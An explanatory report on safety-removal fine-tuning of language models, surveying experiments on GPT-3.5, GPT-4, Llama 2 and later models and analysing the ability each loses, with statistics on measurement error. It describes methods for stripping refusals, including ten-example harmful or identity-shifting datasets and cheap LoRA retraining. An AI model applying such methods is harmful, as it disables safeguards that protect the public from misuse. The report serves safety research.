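# How much general ability language models lose when fine-tuning removes their safety training

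## Safety training, fine-tuning and how lost ability is measured

A large language model is a neural network that predicts text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Companies that turn these models into chat assistants also train them to refuse harmful requests, which is called safety training. Anyone who can train the model further can undo this. Safety removal is further training after which the model answers most requests it used to refuse, and as few as ten examples can be enough. The capability cost is the general ability the model loses, compared with the same model before safety removal.

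Who can train a model further depends on how its developer releases it. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test* defines a closed model as one that users reach only through the developer's own interface, where the developer can restrict or withdraw it. An open-weight model is a file that anyone with enough computing power can download, run and adapt, and nobody can recall it. But *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, pointed out that the large providers were also offering customers further training of closed models, which brings their risks nearer to those of open ones.

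The second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. A developer about to publish weights, or a government judging the release, has to assume that someone will make a version without refusals, and needs to know how able that version will be. The original model's test scores describe what a malicious user gets if the modified version is equally able, but overstate the danger if removing the safety training badly damages the model. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a test suite for modified open-weight models, therefore counts a modification as successful only if the model complies more often and keeps most of its ability, since a model that agrees to everything but can do little is unlikely to help anyone cause harm.

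### How a chat model learns to refuse

In pretraining, the first stage, the network processes trillions of tokens of web pages, academic papers and code, and training adjusts its weights (the billions of numbers that define it) so that it predicts the next token better. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a model from the Allen Institute for AI for which every training stage is public. The version with 32 billion weights went through about 5.5 trillion tokens of pretraining and then two shorter stages, one on selected material such as maths and code and one on long documents. The three stages took about 47 days on as many as 1,024 processors. The result is a base model, which continues text and does not reliably answer questions. Hossain and colleagues read ten outputs of the smallest Llama 3 base model and found that nine only continued the prompt.

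Post-training, which turns the model into an assistant, took about nine days for the same Olmo model. In instruction tuning (also called supervised fine-tuning), the model learns to imitate example dialogues. In preference training, it learns to favour the better of two candidate answers. In reinforcement learning, it writes its own answers, and training adjusts it according to each answer's score. The recipe mixes refusals in with the other examples instead of teaching them in a separate safety stage. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of the recipe, reports 2.1 million instruction-tuning examples and 150,000 preference pairs. CoCoNot, one safety dataset in the mix, supplies 10,957 of the examples (about 0.5%) and 2,203 of the pairs (about 1.5%).

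Refusal appears early in post-training. After instruction tuning alone, the 7-billion-weight Olmo 3 Instruct responded safely to 87.7% of the prompts in HarmBench, a set of 320 harmful requests, and this rose to 94.9% by the end of post-training. But when harmful requests were placed inside a well-known jailbreak (a prompt written to get around refusals), the refusal rate fell from 90.0% to 75.2% over the same stages.

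The clearest evidence that refusing differs from lacking knowledge comes from base models. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) gave 330 harmful instructions to two base models and their safety-trained versions. The Llama 2 base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of them and its chat version to none, while the Gemma base model did so for 85.4% and its safety-trained version for 2.1%. The base models could therefore produce such answers before any safety training. The researchers then compared how each pair of models predicts a harmful answer token by token. The predictions differed most over the first few tokens and much less after that, which suggests that safety training left most of the later text as probable as before. They also made the base models begin their replies with a short refusal phrase. The models then mostly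 continued to refuse, and the most effective phrase reduced the share of harmful answers to 2.1% for Llama 2 and 1.0% for Gemma. Safety training therefore largely makes a model start a refusal, a pattern it already learned in pretraining.

Refusal seems to involve more than one direction in a model's activations (the numbers that pass from layer to layer). *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) found one direction that was both necessary and sufficient for refusing, but *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared 11 sets of refusals and found a different direction for each, with a shared core. *Minionese* (2026) describes work by Zhao and colleagues, who found that recognising harm and refusing are separable mechanisms, so a model can still recognise a request as harmful after it has stopped refusing.

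According to *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026), safety refusals and refusals for lack of knowledge share the same main direction. Removing safety training could therefore make a model less likely to say that it does not know something. A multiple-choice test that does not penalize wrong answers would not detect this change.

The general form of this idea is the superficial alignment hypothesis, that a model learns what it knows in pretraining and post-training mostly teaches it format and style. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, tested this on six open-weight base models and their post-trained versions by comparing the models' answers with what simple classifiers could read from their internal states. The first task was to tell whether a German text came from a human or an AI. The classifiers distinguished the two well, but the models'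 own answers did not, and post-training made those answers worse on average. The second task was to judge whether negated statements were true. The classifiers could read the right answer from every model's internal states, but several base models still answered wrongly, and post-training corrected this.

Laubrock concludes that post-training mainly changes how a judgment in the model's internal state is expressed in its answer, and that this change can be large. Fine-tuning that removes safety training is also post-training, so there is some reason to expect knowledge to survive it. Ordinary tests score only the answers, so a lower score may mean that the model has lost knowledge or that it still has the knowledge but no longer expresses it.

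### What a fine-tuning step does

Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen dataset. Each training example consists of a request x and a desired answer y. In experiments on safety removal, a harmful example pairs a harmful request with an answer that complies. An identity-shifting example has no harmful content and teaches the model to act as an assistant that always obeys.

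At each step the training program takes a batch of examples and computes how improbable the model finds the wanted answers, token by token. The total is the loss:

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

For every weight that may change, the program then works out how steeply the loss rises or falls as that weight changes. This slope is the gradient. The weight moves a short way in the direction that lowers the loss:

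new weight = old weight − learning rate × gradient

With a gradient of 0.5 and a learning rate of 0.00008, the weight moves by 0.00004. Most training programs rescale the gradient first, but the learning rate still affects the size of each step. An epoch is one pass through the whole dataset, so 1,000 examples in batches of 50 make 20 steps per epoch. *WildTrace* (2026) retrained the smaller Olmo 3 model stage by stage with typical settings, using two epochs at a learning rate of 0.00008 for instruction tuning and one epoch at 0.000001 for preference training. The first rate is eighty times the second. Because the same dataset can change a model slightly or substantially depending on these settings, a measured loss of ability is hard to interpret without them.

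Full fine-tuning lets every weight of the model change. For a large model this takes a great deal of memory, and Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, proposed a cheaper method, low-rank adaptation. Take one weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, which turns an input x into the output Wx. LoRA freezes W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B with d rows and r columns and A with r rows and k columns:

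h = Wx + BAx

Training changes only B and A. B starts as all zeros, so the model behaves exactly like the original until the first training step. The rank, r, is small. In GPT-3, the example that Hu and colleagues use, a square matrix of the model's full width is 12,288 × 12,288, or about 151 million weights. At rank 4, B and A together have 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304 weights, or 0.065% as many. Adding BA to W after training gives a model with the same size and speed as the original.

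LoRA can change a model substantially. The product BA has the same dimensions as W and can change every entry in it. The low rank limits the variety of these changes but not their size. Experiments are needed to show whether that limit protects a model's older skills.

Fine-tuning can damage those skills because the same weights serve many purposes, while the training loss is computed only on the new examples. A change that makes the model worse at arithmetic, for example, isn't penalised. Losing earlier skills while training on new data is called catastrophic forgetting, and it can happen without malicious data. Hossain and colleagues encountered it when they reimplemented a published method for protecting models, and they cut the training from the original 50 epochs to five.

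### Measuring refusal and measuring ability

An experiment on lost ability needs to measure, before and after safety training is removed, how often the model refuses harmful requests and how well it does on ordinary tasks. Neither measurement can replace the other. Across 48 combinations of model and modification, Hossain and colleagues found a rank correlation of −0.39 between the change in harmful compliance and the change in general ability. They describe the two as largely independent, though the negative correlation suggests that models that became more compliant tended to lose somewhat more ability.

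The simplest measure of refusal is the attack success rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing. Its weakness is that it can count an empty answer as a success. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, tried to reproduce a published success rate of 43% against GPT-4 and got answers that were mostly vacuous or incoherent. Their alternative is a set of 313 prompts with a grader, itself a language model, that notes whether the model refused and rates from 1 to 5 how specific and how convincing the answer is. With the ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the StrongREJECT score is

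score = (1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

where "refused" is 1 for a refusal and 0 otherwise. A refusal scores 0. An answer with ratings of 4 and 3 scores (0.75 + 0.5) / 2 = 0.625. To check the grader, Souly and colleagues had five people rate answers, which gave 1,361 labelled cases. A plain search for refusal phrases rated the answers 0.48 too high on average, on a scale that only runs to 1, while the StrongREJECT grader was off by 0.01. The price is that willingness and competence end up in one number. A weak model can get a low StrongREJECT score without refusing anything.

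Most experiments measure ability with a handful of standard tests. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) introduced MMLU, which has 14,079 four-option multiple-choice test questions in 57 subjects. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) is a harder successor with ten options per question and more questions that need reasoning. Changing the wording of the prompt shifts its scores by about 2%, compared with 4–5% for MMLU. *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) reports that the full MMLU-Pro set has 12,032 questions. Hossain and colleagues used 560 of them to save computing time.

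GSM8K consists of grade-school maths word problems that take several steps to solve. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that a program can check, such as a length limit. MT-Bench covers open-ended conversation over several turns, and a second language model rates the replies from 1 to 10. MT-Bench scores from different papers are hard to compare because the second model varies. *SafeTuneBed* (2025), an earlier version of TamperBench, used GPT-4o-mini, while TamperBench describes the test with GPT-4 as judge.

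Marking can also go wrong on the multiple-choice tests, because a program usually searches the output for a letter and gives no credit to a model that writes out the right option without its letter. This hardly mattered in most of Hossain and colleagues' runs, since the program and a language-model grader agreed on 98.4% of answers.

The ability tests use ordinary questions that the model also answered before its safety training was removed. They do not measure how accurately it answers questions it used to refuse. The share of the original accuracy lost on those questions is called the jailbreak tax.

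### Relative drop and sampling error

Experiments usually report the capability cost on a test as a relative drop:

relative drop = (score before − score after) / score before

Suppose a model scores 0.45 on MMLU-Pro before its safety training is removed and 0.41 after. Hossain and colleagues measured about 0.45 for the 8-billion-weight Llama 3 Instruct. The score falls by 4 percentage points, a relative drop of 0.04 / 0.45 = 8.9%. Some studies set a utility limit, which means they discard any altered model whose relative drop exceeds a set percentage. TamperBench sets the limit at 10%, so this model would just pass.

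The relative drop treats zero as the floor, but guessing among ten options gives a score of about 0.10. The model therefore started 0.35 above chance and lost 0.04 of that, or 11.4%. On MMLU, which has four options and a floor of 0.25, the same two scores would mean that the model had lost a fifth of its advantage over guessing. The relative drop is convenient, but it understates losses when scores are near chance.

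The other difficulty is that 0.45 and 0.41 are estimates. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger pool of possible questions. If the model gets a share p of n questions right, the standard error of that share is

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

and about 95% of such estimates fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true value. For the difference between two scores, one squares the two standard errors, adds them and takes the square root. The table applies this to the example, first with 560 questions and then with 14,000, roughly the size of MMLU's test set.

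| Questions | Standard error of 0.45 | Standard error of 0.41 | 95% interval for the fall of 0.04 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 560 | 0.021 | 0.021 | −0.018 to 0.098 |
| 14,000 | 0.0042 | 0.0042 | 0.028 to 0.052 |

With 560 questions, the result is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a relative drop of more than 20%. With 14,000 questions, there is certainly a loss, but the relative drop could be anywhere from 6% to 11%, so the model may or may not be within a 10% limit.

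This calculation is too pessimistic in one respect, because it treats the two scores as if they came from separate sets of questions. Both versions of the model normally answer the same ones, and they tend to find the same ones hard. Miller recommends taking the difference question by question, which gives

SE of the difference = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2 × SE₁ × SE₂ × correlation)

If the correlation between the two versions' results is 0.5, the interval for 560 questions narrows to between −0.001 and 0.081, which still includes zero. The results of a fine-tuned model and its original are probably more correlated than that. At a correlation of 0.7, the interval runs from 0.008 to 0.072, so the loss is distinguishable from zero. Few conclusions about small losses in capability are safe without knowing which of these calculations applies. Miller calculates that a test needs about 1,000 questions to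 have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.03, under assumptions he calls fictional but reasonable.

The true uncertainty can be larger than the formula gives, for two reasons. First, questions may come in related groups. MGSM has the same grade-school maths problems in several languages, and Miller found that allowing for these groups nearly doubled the standard error. Second, the formula covers only the uncertainty from the choice of questions. Fine-tuning the same model twice on the same examples in a different order produces slightly different models with different scores, and the only way to learn how much the scores vary is to repeat the training.

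## The 2023 experiments on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2

Meta published the weights of Llama 2, a family of models with 7, 13 and 70 billion weights, in July 2023. A month later OpenAI began letting customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 Turbo, one of the models behind ChatGPT. In October and November five papers reported that less than $250 of fine-tuning was enough to make these and several other models comply with most harmful requests. All five also concluded, with varying caution, that the models kept most of their general ability. These papers are the source of the idea that removing safety training barely reduces ability. The researchers were mainly interested in refusals, though, and gathered much less evidence about ability.

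Meta had put a lot of work into the safety training, which *Llama 2* (2023) describes in three steps. The model first learned to imitate safe answers to adversarial prompts. Reinforcement learning then favoured answers that a separate safety model scored highly. Finally, Meta collected the model's answers to prompts that began with a safety reminder, and trained it to give those safer answers without the reminder. According to Gade, Lermen and colleagues (2023) in *BadLlama*, Meta hired more than 350 people for the first step alone.

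### Harmful, identity-shifting and ordinary examples

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned two models. They trained GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's service, where customers upload examples and control only the number of passes over them, and they updated all 7 billion weights of Llama 2-Chat 7B. They then gave both models 330 harmful instructions, 30 for each of 11 uses that the companies' policies prohibit, and had GPT-4 rate the harmfulness of each answer from 1 to 5, where 5 means the answer carries out the request completely. Four of the researchers also rated 400 answers, and their ratings had a rank correlation of 0.84 with GPT-4's.

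Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples cost less than $0.20 and raised the share of its answers rated 5 for harmfulness from 1.8% to 88.8%. For Llama 2, five weight updates on ten examples raised the share from 0.3% to 50.0%. With 100 examples, the share was 91.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 80.0% for Llama 2. Stanford HAI described the ten-example result for policymakers in a January 2024 brief.

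Identity-shifting examples achieve nearly the same effect without any harmful content. Qi and colleagues wrote ten. In five, the assistant takes a new name and says it follows every instruction. In the other five, it agrees using a fixed phrase, then carries out a harmless request. Training makes the words in these answers more probable, and because the same phrase opens one answer after another, the model learns to begin that way whatever the request is. Qi, Panda and colleagues showed in 2024 that refusing depends heavily on the first few words of a reply. A model that has already agreed therefore tends to go on and answer.

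The researchers tested the models in the same format as the training examples, with the same standing instruction before each conversation. Under these conditions the original models gave no answers rated 5, so the instruction alone did not produce such answers. After training, up to 87.3% of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers and up to 72.1% of Llama 2's were rated 5. Neither GPT-4 nor any of the moderation tools the researchers tried flagged the ten training examples.

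Training on identity-shifting data removes refusals less reliably than training on harmful examples. GPT-3.5 Turbo still refused most requests after only a few passes over the identity-shifting data. On Llama 2, LoRA worked almost as well as full fine-tuning (67.3% against 72.1%), but two other methods that train only a small number of added weights reached 13.9% and 0%. With 100 harmful examples, those two methods reached 67.6% and 42.4%.

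Qi and colleagues also trained the models on ordinary instruction data, after removing the safety-related examples. One pass over Alpaca, a set of about 50,000 instructions with answers from an older OpenAI model, raised the share of answers rated 5 from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama 2. Dolly, a set of about 14,600 examples written by Databricks employees, had a slightly smaller effect. More passes over Alpaca did not make the models more harmful. After five passes, the share for GPT-3.5 Turbo was down to 23.0%, and the researchers suspect that overfitting (learning the training examples too closely) had also made the model worse at answering harmful requests. If so, a lower harmfulness score can reflect lost ability as well as more refusals.

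### What GPT-3.5 Turbo lost

The paper's main text is almost entirely about harmfulness. An appendix has ability scores for three of the GPT-3.5 Turbo models, measured on MT-Bench's 1-to-10 scale.

| Training data for GPT-3.5 Turbo | Answers rated 5 for harmfulness | MT-Bench score | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0% to 5.5%, depending on the standing instruction | 8.00 | – |
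| 100 harmful examples | 91.8% | 7.46 | 6.8% |
| 10 identity-shifting examples | 87.3% | 6.62 | 17.3% |
| Alpaca, one pass | 31.8% | 6.68 | 16.5% |

Qi and colleagues call the first loss slight and the other two non-trivial. For comparison, they give scores of 6.86 for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat and 6.65 for the 13-billion-weight version. The model trained on harmful examples was still clearly better than the best Llama 2. The model trained on identity-shifting examples had fallen to the level of a mid-sized model that anyone could download, so a malicious user would have gained little by starting from GPT-3.5 Turbo.

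Removing more refusals did not mean a greater loss of ability. Ability fell least after training on the harmful examples, even though they removed the most refusals. Alpaca removed the fewest and reduced ability about as much as the identity-shifting examples did. The style and quality of the training answers may matter more. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored highly because of careful instruction tuning and reinforcement learning, and the researchers were not surprised that fine-tuning on another, simpler instruction dataset made it worse. The identity-shifting examples taught the model to open its replies with a stock phrase, which could lower its MT-Bench score for style even where the content is as good as before, and the score doesn't show which of the two caused a drop.

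The same appendix has results for the model trained on 100 harmful examples on seven tasks from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. Its scores rose on all three tasks that require a free-form answer. For example, its accuracy rose from 3.8% to 7.5% on a task that asks for a suitable case to cite. Its scores fell on all four tasks that require a single yes, no or letter. The largest fall was from 70.9% to 59.8%, on a yes/no task about causality. That is a relative drop of 15.7%, but if guessing gets half the questions right, the model lost more than half of its advantage over guessing.

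The researchers also noticed the gain on citations in ordinary use. When they asked for ten cases relevant to fair use in copyright law, the original model made up hypothetical ones, while the modified model listed real ones. They suggest that the effect on each task depends on how far the original post-training or the new examples covered it, but seven tasks are too few to test this.

All of these scores are for GPT-3.5 Turbo. Qi and colleagues report only harmfulness for Llama 2, so the early evidence on the ability of open-weight models comes from other papers.

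### Eight open-weight models and 100 examples

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Shadow Alignment*, made the widest comparison of the five. They used full fine-tuning on 100 harmful examples to modify eight chat models from five organisations, each with 7 or 13 billion weights. They then tested the models on 200 harmful questions from three categories that the training examples did not cover. The original models answered between 0% and 25.5% of these questions, and the modified ones answered at least 98%. The 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat answered 93.0% after training on 50 examples, 99.5% after 100, and 100% after 500.

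They compared each fine-tuned model with its original on six tests: MMLU, GSM8K, BIG-Bench Hard (difficult reasoning tasks), TyDiQA (questions in 11 languages), BoolQ (reading comprehension) and PIQA (common sense about physical objects). The table shows the percentage scores before and after fine-tuning for seven of the models. The average for the eighth, the 13-billion-weight Vicuna, went from 55.1 to 55.0.

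| Model | MMLU | GSM8K | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2-Chat 7B | 46.6 → 47.0 | 26.1 → 25.7 | 47.2 → 47.3 |
| Llama 2-Chat 13B | 54.6 → 54.5 | 43.1 → 40.6 | 55.8 → 55.1 |
| Falcon 7B | 26.0 → 26.3 | 3.6 → 4.4 | 35.0 → 35.6 |
| InternLM 7B | 51.7 → 51.5 | 33.4 → 32.9 | 46.2 → 48.8 |
| Baichuan 2 7B | 53.8 → 53.6 | 33.2 → 32.4 | 49.1 → 48.4 |
| Baichuan 2 13B | 57.3 → 57.1 | 57.3 → 54.3 | 57.1 → 57.5 |
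| Vicuna 7B | 51.3 → 50.8 | 23.7 → 21.3 | 49.5 → 48.5 |

Yang and colleagues conclude from the averages that the models kept their abilities. But the averages look stable partly because large changes in opposite directions cancel out. The smaller Baichuan model gained 7.9 points on BIG-Bench Hard, a reasoning test, and lost 6.3 on PIQA and 4.7 on TyDiQA, where it had started at only 20.6. Its average fell by 0.7. The researchers think that safety training may have been holding back the models whose reasoning scores rose, and that removing it restored the ability. But Falcon's BIG-Bench Hard score fell by 6.4 points, and the paper doesn't test whether the gains came from recovered ability or from a change in how the models write out their answers.

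The researchers also gave the original and modified versions of Llama 2 and other models 780 ordinary prompts from four collections. They compared the replies using GPT-4 and an automatic quality score and found no obvious difference. However, scores on TruthfulQA, a test of questions that invite common misconceptions, fell as the number of harmful training examples increased.

### Llama 2 with and without LoRA

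Two papers by overlapping groups of researchers appeared at the end of October. In one, Gade and colleagues retrained the 13-billion-weight Llama 2-Chat for less than $200, without LoRA or a similar shortcut. They estimated that the computing time for pretraining the model had cost about $553,000. They deliberately withheld the training data, method and weights, and did not publish the number of training examples.

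The researchers first tested refusals with AdvBench, a set of 520 harmful instructions. After fine-tuning, the share that the model refused fell from 99.03% to 2.11%. They counted refusals by searching for stock phrases, and they doubted the test because it is repetitive (24 of the instructions are variations on a single request). They therefore wrote a more careful test, RefusalBench, with 783 instructions in seven categories, and hired three people to judge the answers without knowing which model had produced them. The modified model complied with about 99.5% of the requests in most categories and 90% in the hate speech category.

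The comparison also included an "uncensored" Llama 2 model that other developers had trained not to refuse requests. It complied less often than BadLlama, and a human rater found it less helpful in every category. Retraining the finished chat model therefore seems to have produced a more useful model than the other developers' approach. However, the helpfulness rating counts a refusal as zero, so part of the difference comes from how often each model refused.

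Gade and colleagues ran eight common tests of general ability and plotted the scores in a chart. They describe the modified model as slightly worse on most of the tests and slightly better on one, OpenBookQA. This is weak evidence about the size of the loss, but small drops on most of the tests are harder to attribute to chance than a small drop on one.

Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish (2023), in *LoRA Fine-tuning Efficiently Undoes Safety Training in Llama 2-Chat 70B*, fine-tuned all three sizes of Llama 2-Chat with LoRA, using one processor and again spending less than $200. The modified 70-billion-weight model refused 5 of the 520 AdvBench instructions. On RefusalBench it refused 5 of 783, compared with 744 for the original. One person also read all the modified model's answers to check for refusals that the phrase search had missed. The search is not very stable. An earlier version of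 the paper reported 618 refusals for the original model, though this difference matters little compared with the fall to 5.

Lermen and colleagues measured ability with two tests, MMLU and HellaSwag, which asks for the most plausible ending to a short passage. The 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model's MMLU score rose from 0.62 to 0.63 after fine-tuning, and its HellaSwag score rose from 0.82 to 0.83. They chart the results for the 7- and 13-billion-weight models and describe performance as generally similar. They later applied the method to Mixtral, a newer open-weight model from Mistral. Its MMLU score fell from 0.6834 to 0.6764 and its HellaSwag score from 0.8591 to 0.8525, which they count as no effect.

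### GPT-4 and 340 examples

GPT-4 was the most capable model available at the time, and OpenAI allowed only selected users to fine-tune it. Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2023), in *Removing RLHF Protections in GPT-4 via Fine-Tuning*, got access as part of a safety test with the company. They trained the model on 340 harmful examples and estimated the whole procedure would cost under $245. The original GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 4 of 59 test requests, and the fine-tuned version gave them to 56. Training on about 30 examples was nearly as effective, though more of the answers then included some discouragement.

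When the researchers asked directly, the modified GPT-4 still refused 6 of 16 harder, unfamiliar requests. It answered those 6 after further conversation, but the same approach did not work on the original GPT-4.

Zhan and colleagues ran five ability tests on GPT-4 and on a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with the same kind of training:

| Test | GPT-4 before | GPT-4 after | GPT-3.5 before | GPT-3.5 after |
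|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 0.820 | 0.813 | 0.690 | 0.687 |
| AGIEval (exam questions) | 0.533 | 0.514 | 0.392 | 0.397 |
| GSM8K | 0.37 | 0.35 | 0.02 | 0.03 |
| WinoGrande (what a pronoun refers to) | 0.851 | 0.821 | 0.549 | 0.552 |
| TruthfulQA, informativeness only | 0.985 | 0.996 | 0.956 | 0.998 |

They conclude that removing the safety training "does not decrease usefulness", but GPT-4's score fell on four of the five tests, with relative drops from 0.9% on MMLU to 5.4% on GSM8K. Guessing on WinoGrande gets about 0.5 because each question has two options, and the fall of 0.030 is 8.5% of GPT-4's advantage over guessing. The one score that rose measures whether an answer contains information, true or false, so a model that has learned not to decline or hedge will automatically do better on it.

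Some of the GPT-3.5 results can't show a loss, because its WinoGrande score was close to chance before the training and it got only 2% on GSM8K. The smallest Llama 2-Chat scored 26.1% on GSM8K in Yang and colleagues' experiment. A problem with the prompts or the marking is more likely than GPT-3.5 Turbo being thirteen times worse at primary-school maths than a small open-weight model. GPT-4's score of 0.37 may be too low for the same reason.

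The losses were small compared with the gap between the models. The modified GPT-4 scored 0.813 on MMLU and the original GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 0.690, so someone who wanted a capable model without refusals was much better off modifying GPT-4 than GPT-3.5 Turbo. OpenAI began to filter some harmful inputs after the researchers told it about the method, but their training examples still passed the filters.

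### The five designs compared

| Paper | Models with ability scores | Training examples | Method | Ability tests | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qi and colleagues | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 100 harmful, or 10 identity-shifting | OpenAI's service | MT-Bench, seven LegalBench tasks | MT-Bench down 6.8% (harmful) or 17.3% (identity-shifting); three legal tasks up and four down (harmful) |
| Yang and colleagues | Eight open-weight models, 7B and 13B | 100 harmful | Full fine-tuning | Six tests | Averages between 1.0 point down and 2.6 points up |
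| Gade and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 13B | Unpublished | Fine-tuning without LoRA | Eight tests | Slightly down on most, up on one |
| Lermen and colleagues | Llama 2-Chat 7B, 13B and 70B; Mixtral | Unpublished | LoRA | MMLU, HellaSwag | 70B up 0.01 on both; Mixtral down 0.007 on both |
| Zhan and colleagues | GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 340 harmful | OpenAI's service | Five tests | GPT-4 down on four, up on one |

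The table does not show whether LoRA protects ability. The only experiment with a clear gain on both of its tests used LoRA, but it also used the largest Llama 2 model, its own training data and just two tests. The five designs differ in nearly everything, and none of the researchers compared LoRA with full fine-tuning on the same model and data while measuring ability. The gain also did not carry over to the next model that Lermen and colleagues tried, Mixtral, which lost a little ability under LoRA.

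### Whether a gain of 0.01 means anything

If Lermen and colleagues used all 14,079 MMLU questions, each of their two scores has a standard error of about 0.004 by Miller's formula. If the scores are independent, the 95% interval for the gain runs from −0.001 to 0.021, so the modified model may be no better than the original. If the two models' results on the same questions have a correlation of 0.5, the interval narrows to 0.002 to 0.018, and the gain is probably real.

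But this treats the two scores as exact, and the paper gives them to only two decimal places. Scores of 0.624 before fine-tuning and 0.626 after would also appear as 0.62 and 0.63. The measured gain could be anything from almost zero to almost 0.02, and at the low end it is well within sampling error under either calculation. The same problem affects HellaSwag. The safest reading is that the 70-billion-weight model did not change measurably.

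The scores are better evidence against a substantial loss. If the two models got the same score before rounding, even the interval from the independent calculation extends only to about −0.011, a relative drop of 1.8%. So the loss on MMLU was probably below 2%, not counting variation between training runs.

Mixtral's scores have four decimal places, so rounding isn't a concern. Its MMLU score fell by 0.0070. The 95% interval for this change includes zero if the two versions' results have a correlation of 0.5, but not if the correlation is 0.7. So the fall may be real. It is about as large as the rise for Llama 2.

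MMLU results from the other papers are consistent with this. The scores given above cover eleven models before and after fine-tuning. These are the seven in the table from Yang and colleagues' experiment, the largest Llama 2, Mixtral, GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. The changes range from a 0.7-point drop to a 1-point gain, with a median drop of 0.2 points. Eight of the eleven scores fell. Falcon's was one of the three that rose, but it started at 26.0, so close to chance that it had little room to fall. This kind of training leaves MMLU scores nearly unchanged, and the gain for the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 is the exception.

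### What two multiple-choice tests can support

MMLU and HellaSwag are both multiple-choice tests. Yang and colleagues scored MMLU by checking which answer the model assigned the highest probability, so the model did not have to write anything. A model could get worse at working through a problem or writing a coherent page of text and still keep its score on such a test.

The maths results show some sign of this. On GSM8K the model has to write out its working, and a mistake in any step usually spoils the answer. Scores fell for all seven models in the tables above that could solve more than a few percent of the problems: the two Llama 2 models, InternLM, both Baichuan models and the smaller Vicuna in the *Shadow Alignment* experiment, and GPT-4. The relative drops ranged from 1.5% to 10.1%. On MMLU the same models lost at most 1% and one gained slightly, so a study that tested only MMLU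 would have missed the pattern. If each score were equally likely to rise or fall, independently of the others, all seven would fall once in 128 tries. That figure somewhat overstates the evidence, because six of the models were fine-tuned on the same examples and the pattern was picked out afterwards from many results.

MT-Bench, the only one of these tests that rates long replies in conversation, shows the largest losses. GPT-3.5 Turbo's score fell by 6.8% after training on harmful examples, while its MMLU score fell by 0.4% in a separate experiment by Zhan and colleagues. The experiments used different training data, so the comparison is rough, but the difference is large enough to make MMLU a poor substitute for a test of written answers.

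On LegalBench, by contrast, scores fell on the yes/no and multiple-choice tasks and rose on the free-form ones. Multiple-choice scores therefore do not consistently understate the damage. They measure different abilities from free-form scores, and which kind of task suffers more seems to depend on the model and the training data. For the 70-billion-weight Llama 2, the two tests are evidence that it could still recognise correct answers and plausible endings about as well as before. They do not show how well it could still reason in writing or hold a conversation, or how accurately it answered the questions it used to refuse.

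## Why refusals disappear before general ability: a 2026 study of 100-example fine-tuning

The 2023 experiments showed that a model could stop refusing while its test scores barely moved, but they did not explain why. To find the reason, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuned two open-weight models on ordinary instructions with no harmful content, then measured how sensitive refusals and other skills were to changes in the weights. They argue that refusing depends on a few directions near the model's output, which a small change can disturb, while other skills are less easily disturbed. But one of the two models lost between 20% and 25% of its MMLU score after only 100 examples, so the ability scores fit this explanation less well than the paper's summary suggests.

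### What 100 and 5,000 ordinary examples did

Guo and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Qwen 2.5 7B Instruct, each as released and in two versions with extra safety training, one on 256 examples and one on about 10,000. The extra training brought the attack success rate down to 0% on HEx-PHI, the 330 harmful instructions from the 2023 work by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. Guo and colleagues then applied full fine-tuning with between 100 and 5,000 examples from Alpaca, the instruction dataset that Qi, Zeng and colleagues had also used. Training took 25 weight updates on the smallest set and 1,250 on the largest. The table gives averages over two runs, in percent.

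| Model | Attack success before → 100 → 5,000 | MMLU before → 100 → 5,000 | Relative drop in MMLU at 100 | Relative drop in MMLU at 5,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, as released | 6.2 → 75.4 → 71.2 | 68.6 → 55.0 → 28.0 | 19.9% | 59.3% |
| Llama, 256 safety examples | 0 → 85.7 → 74.8 | 66.5 → 52.5 → 30.6 | 21.1% | 54.0% |
| Llama, 10,000 safety examples | 0 → 59.6 → 67.6 | 63.1 → 47.2 → 27.6 | 25.2% | 56.3% |
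| Qwen, as released | 7.3 → 63.6 → 57.9 | 74.3 → 69.7 → 50.6 | 6.1% | 31.9% |
| Qwen, 256 safety examples | 0 → 72.4 → 69.4 | 74.0 → 70.9 → 49.3 | 4.1% | 33.4% |
| Qwen, 10,000 safety examples | 0 → 67.5 → 57.6 | 73.7 → 68.7 → 48.5 | 6.9% | 34.2% |

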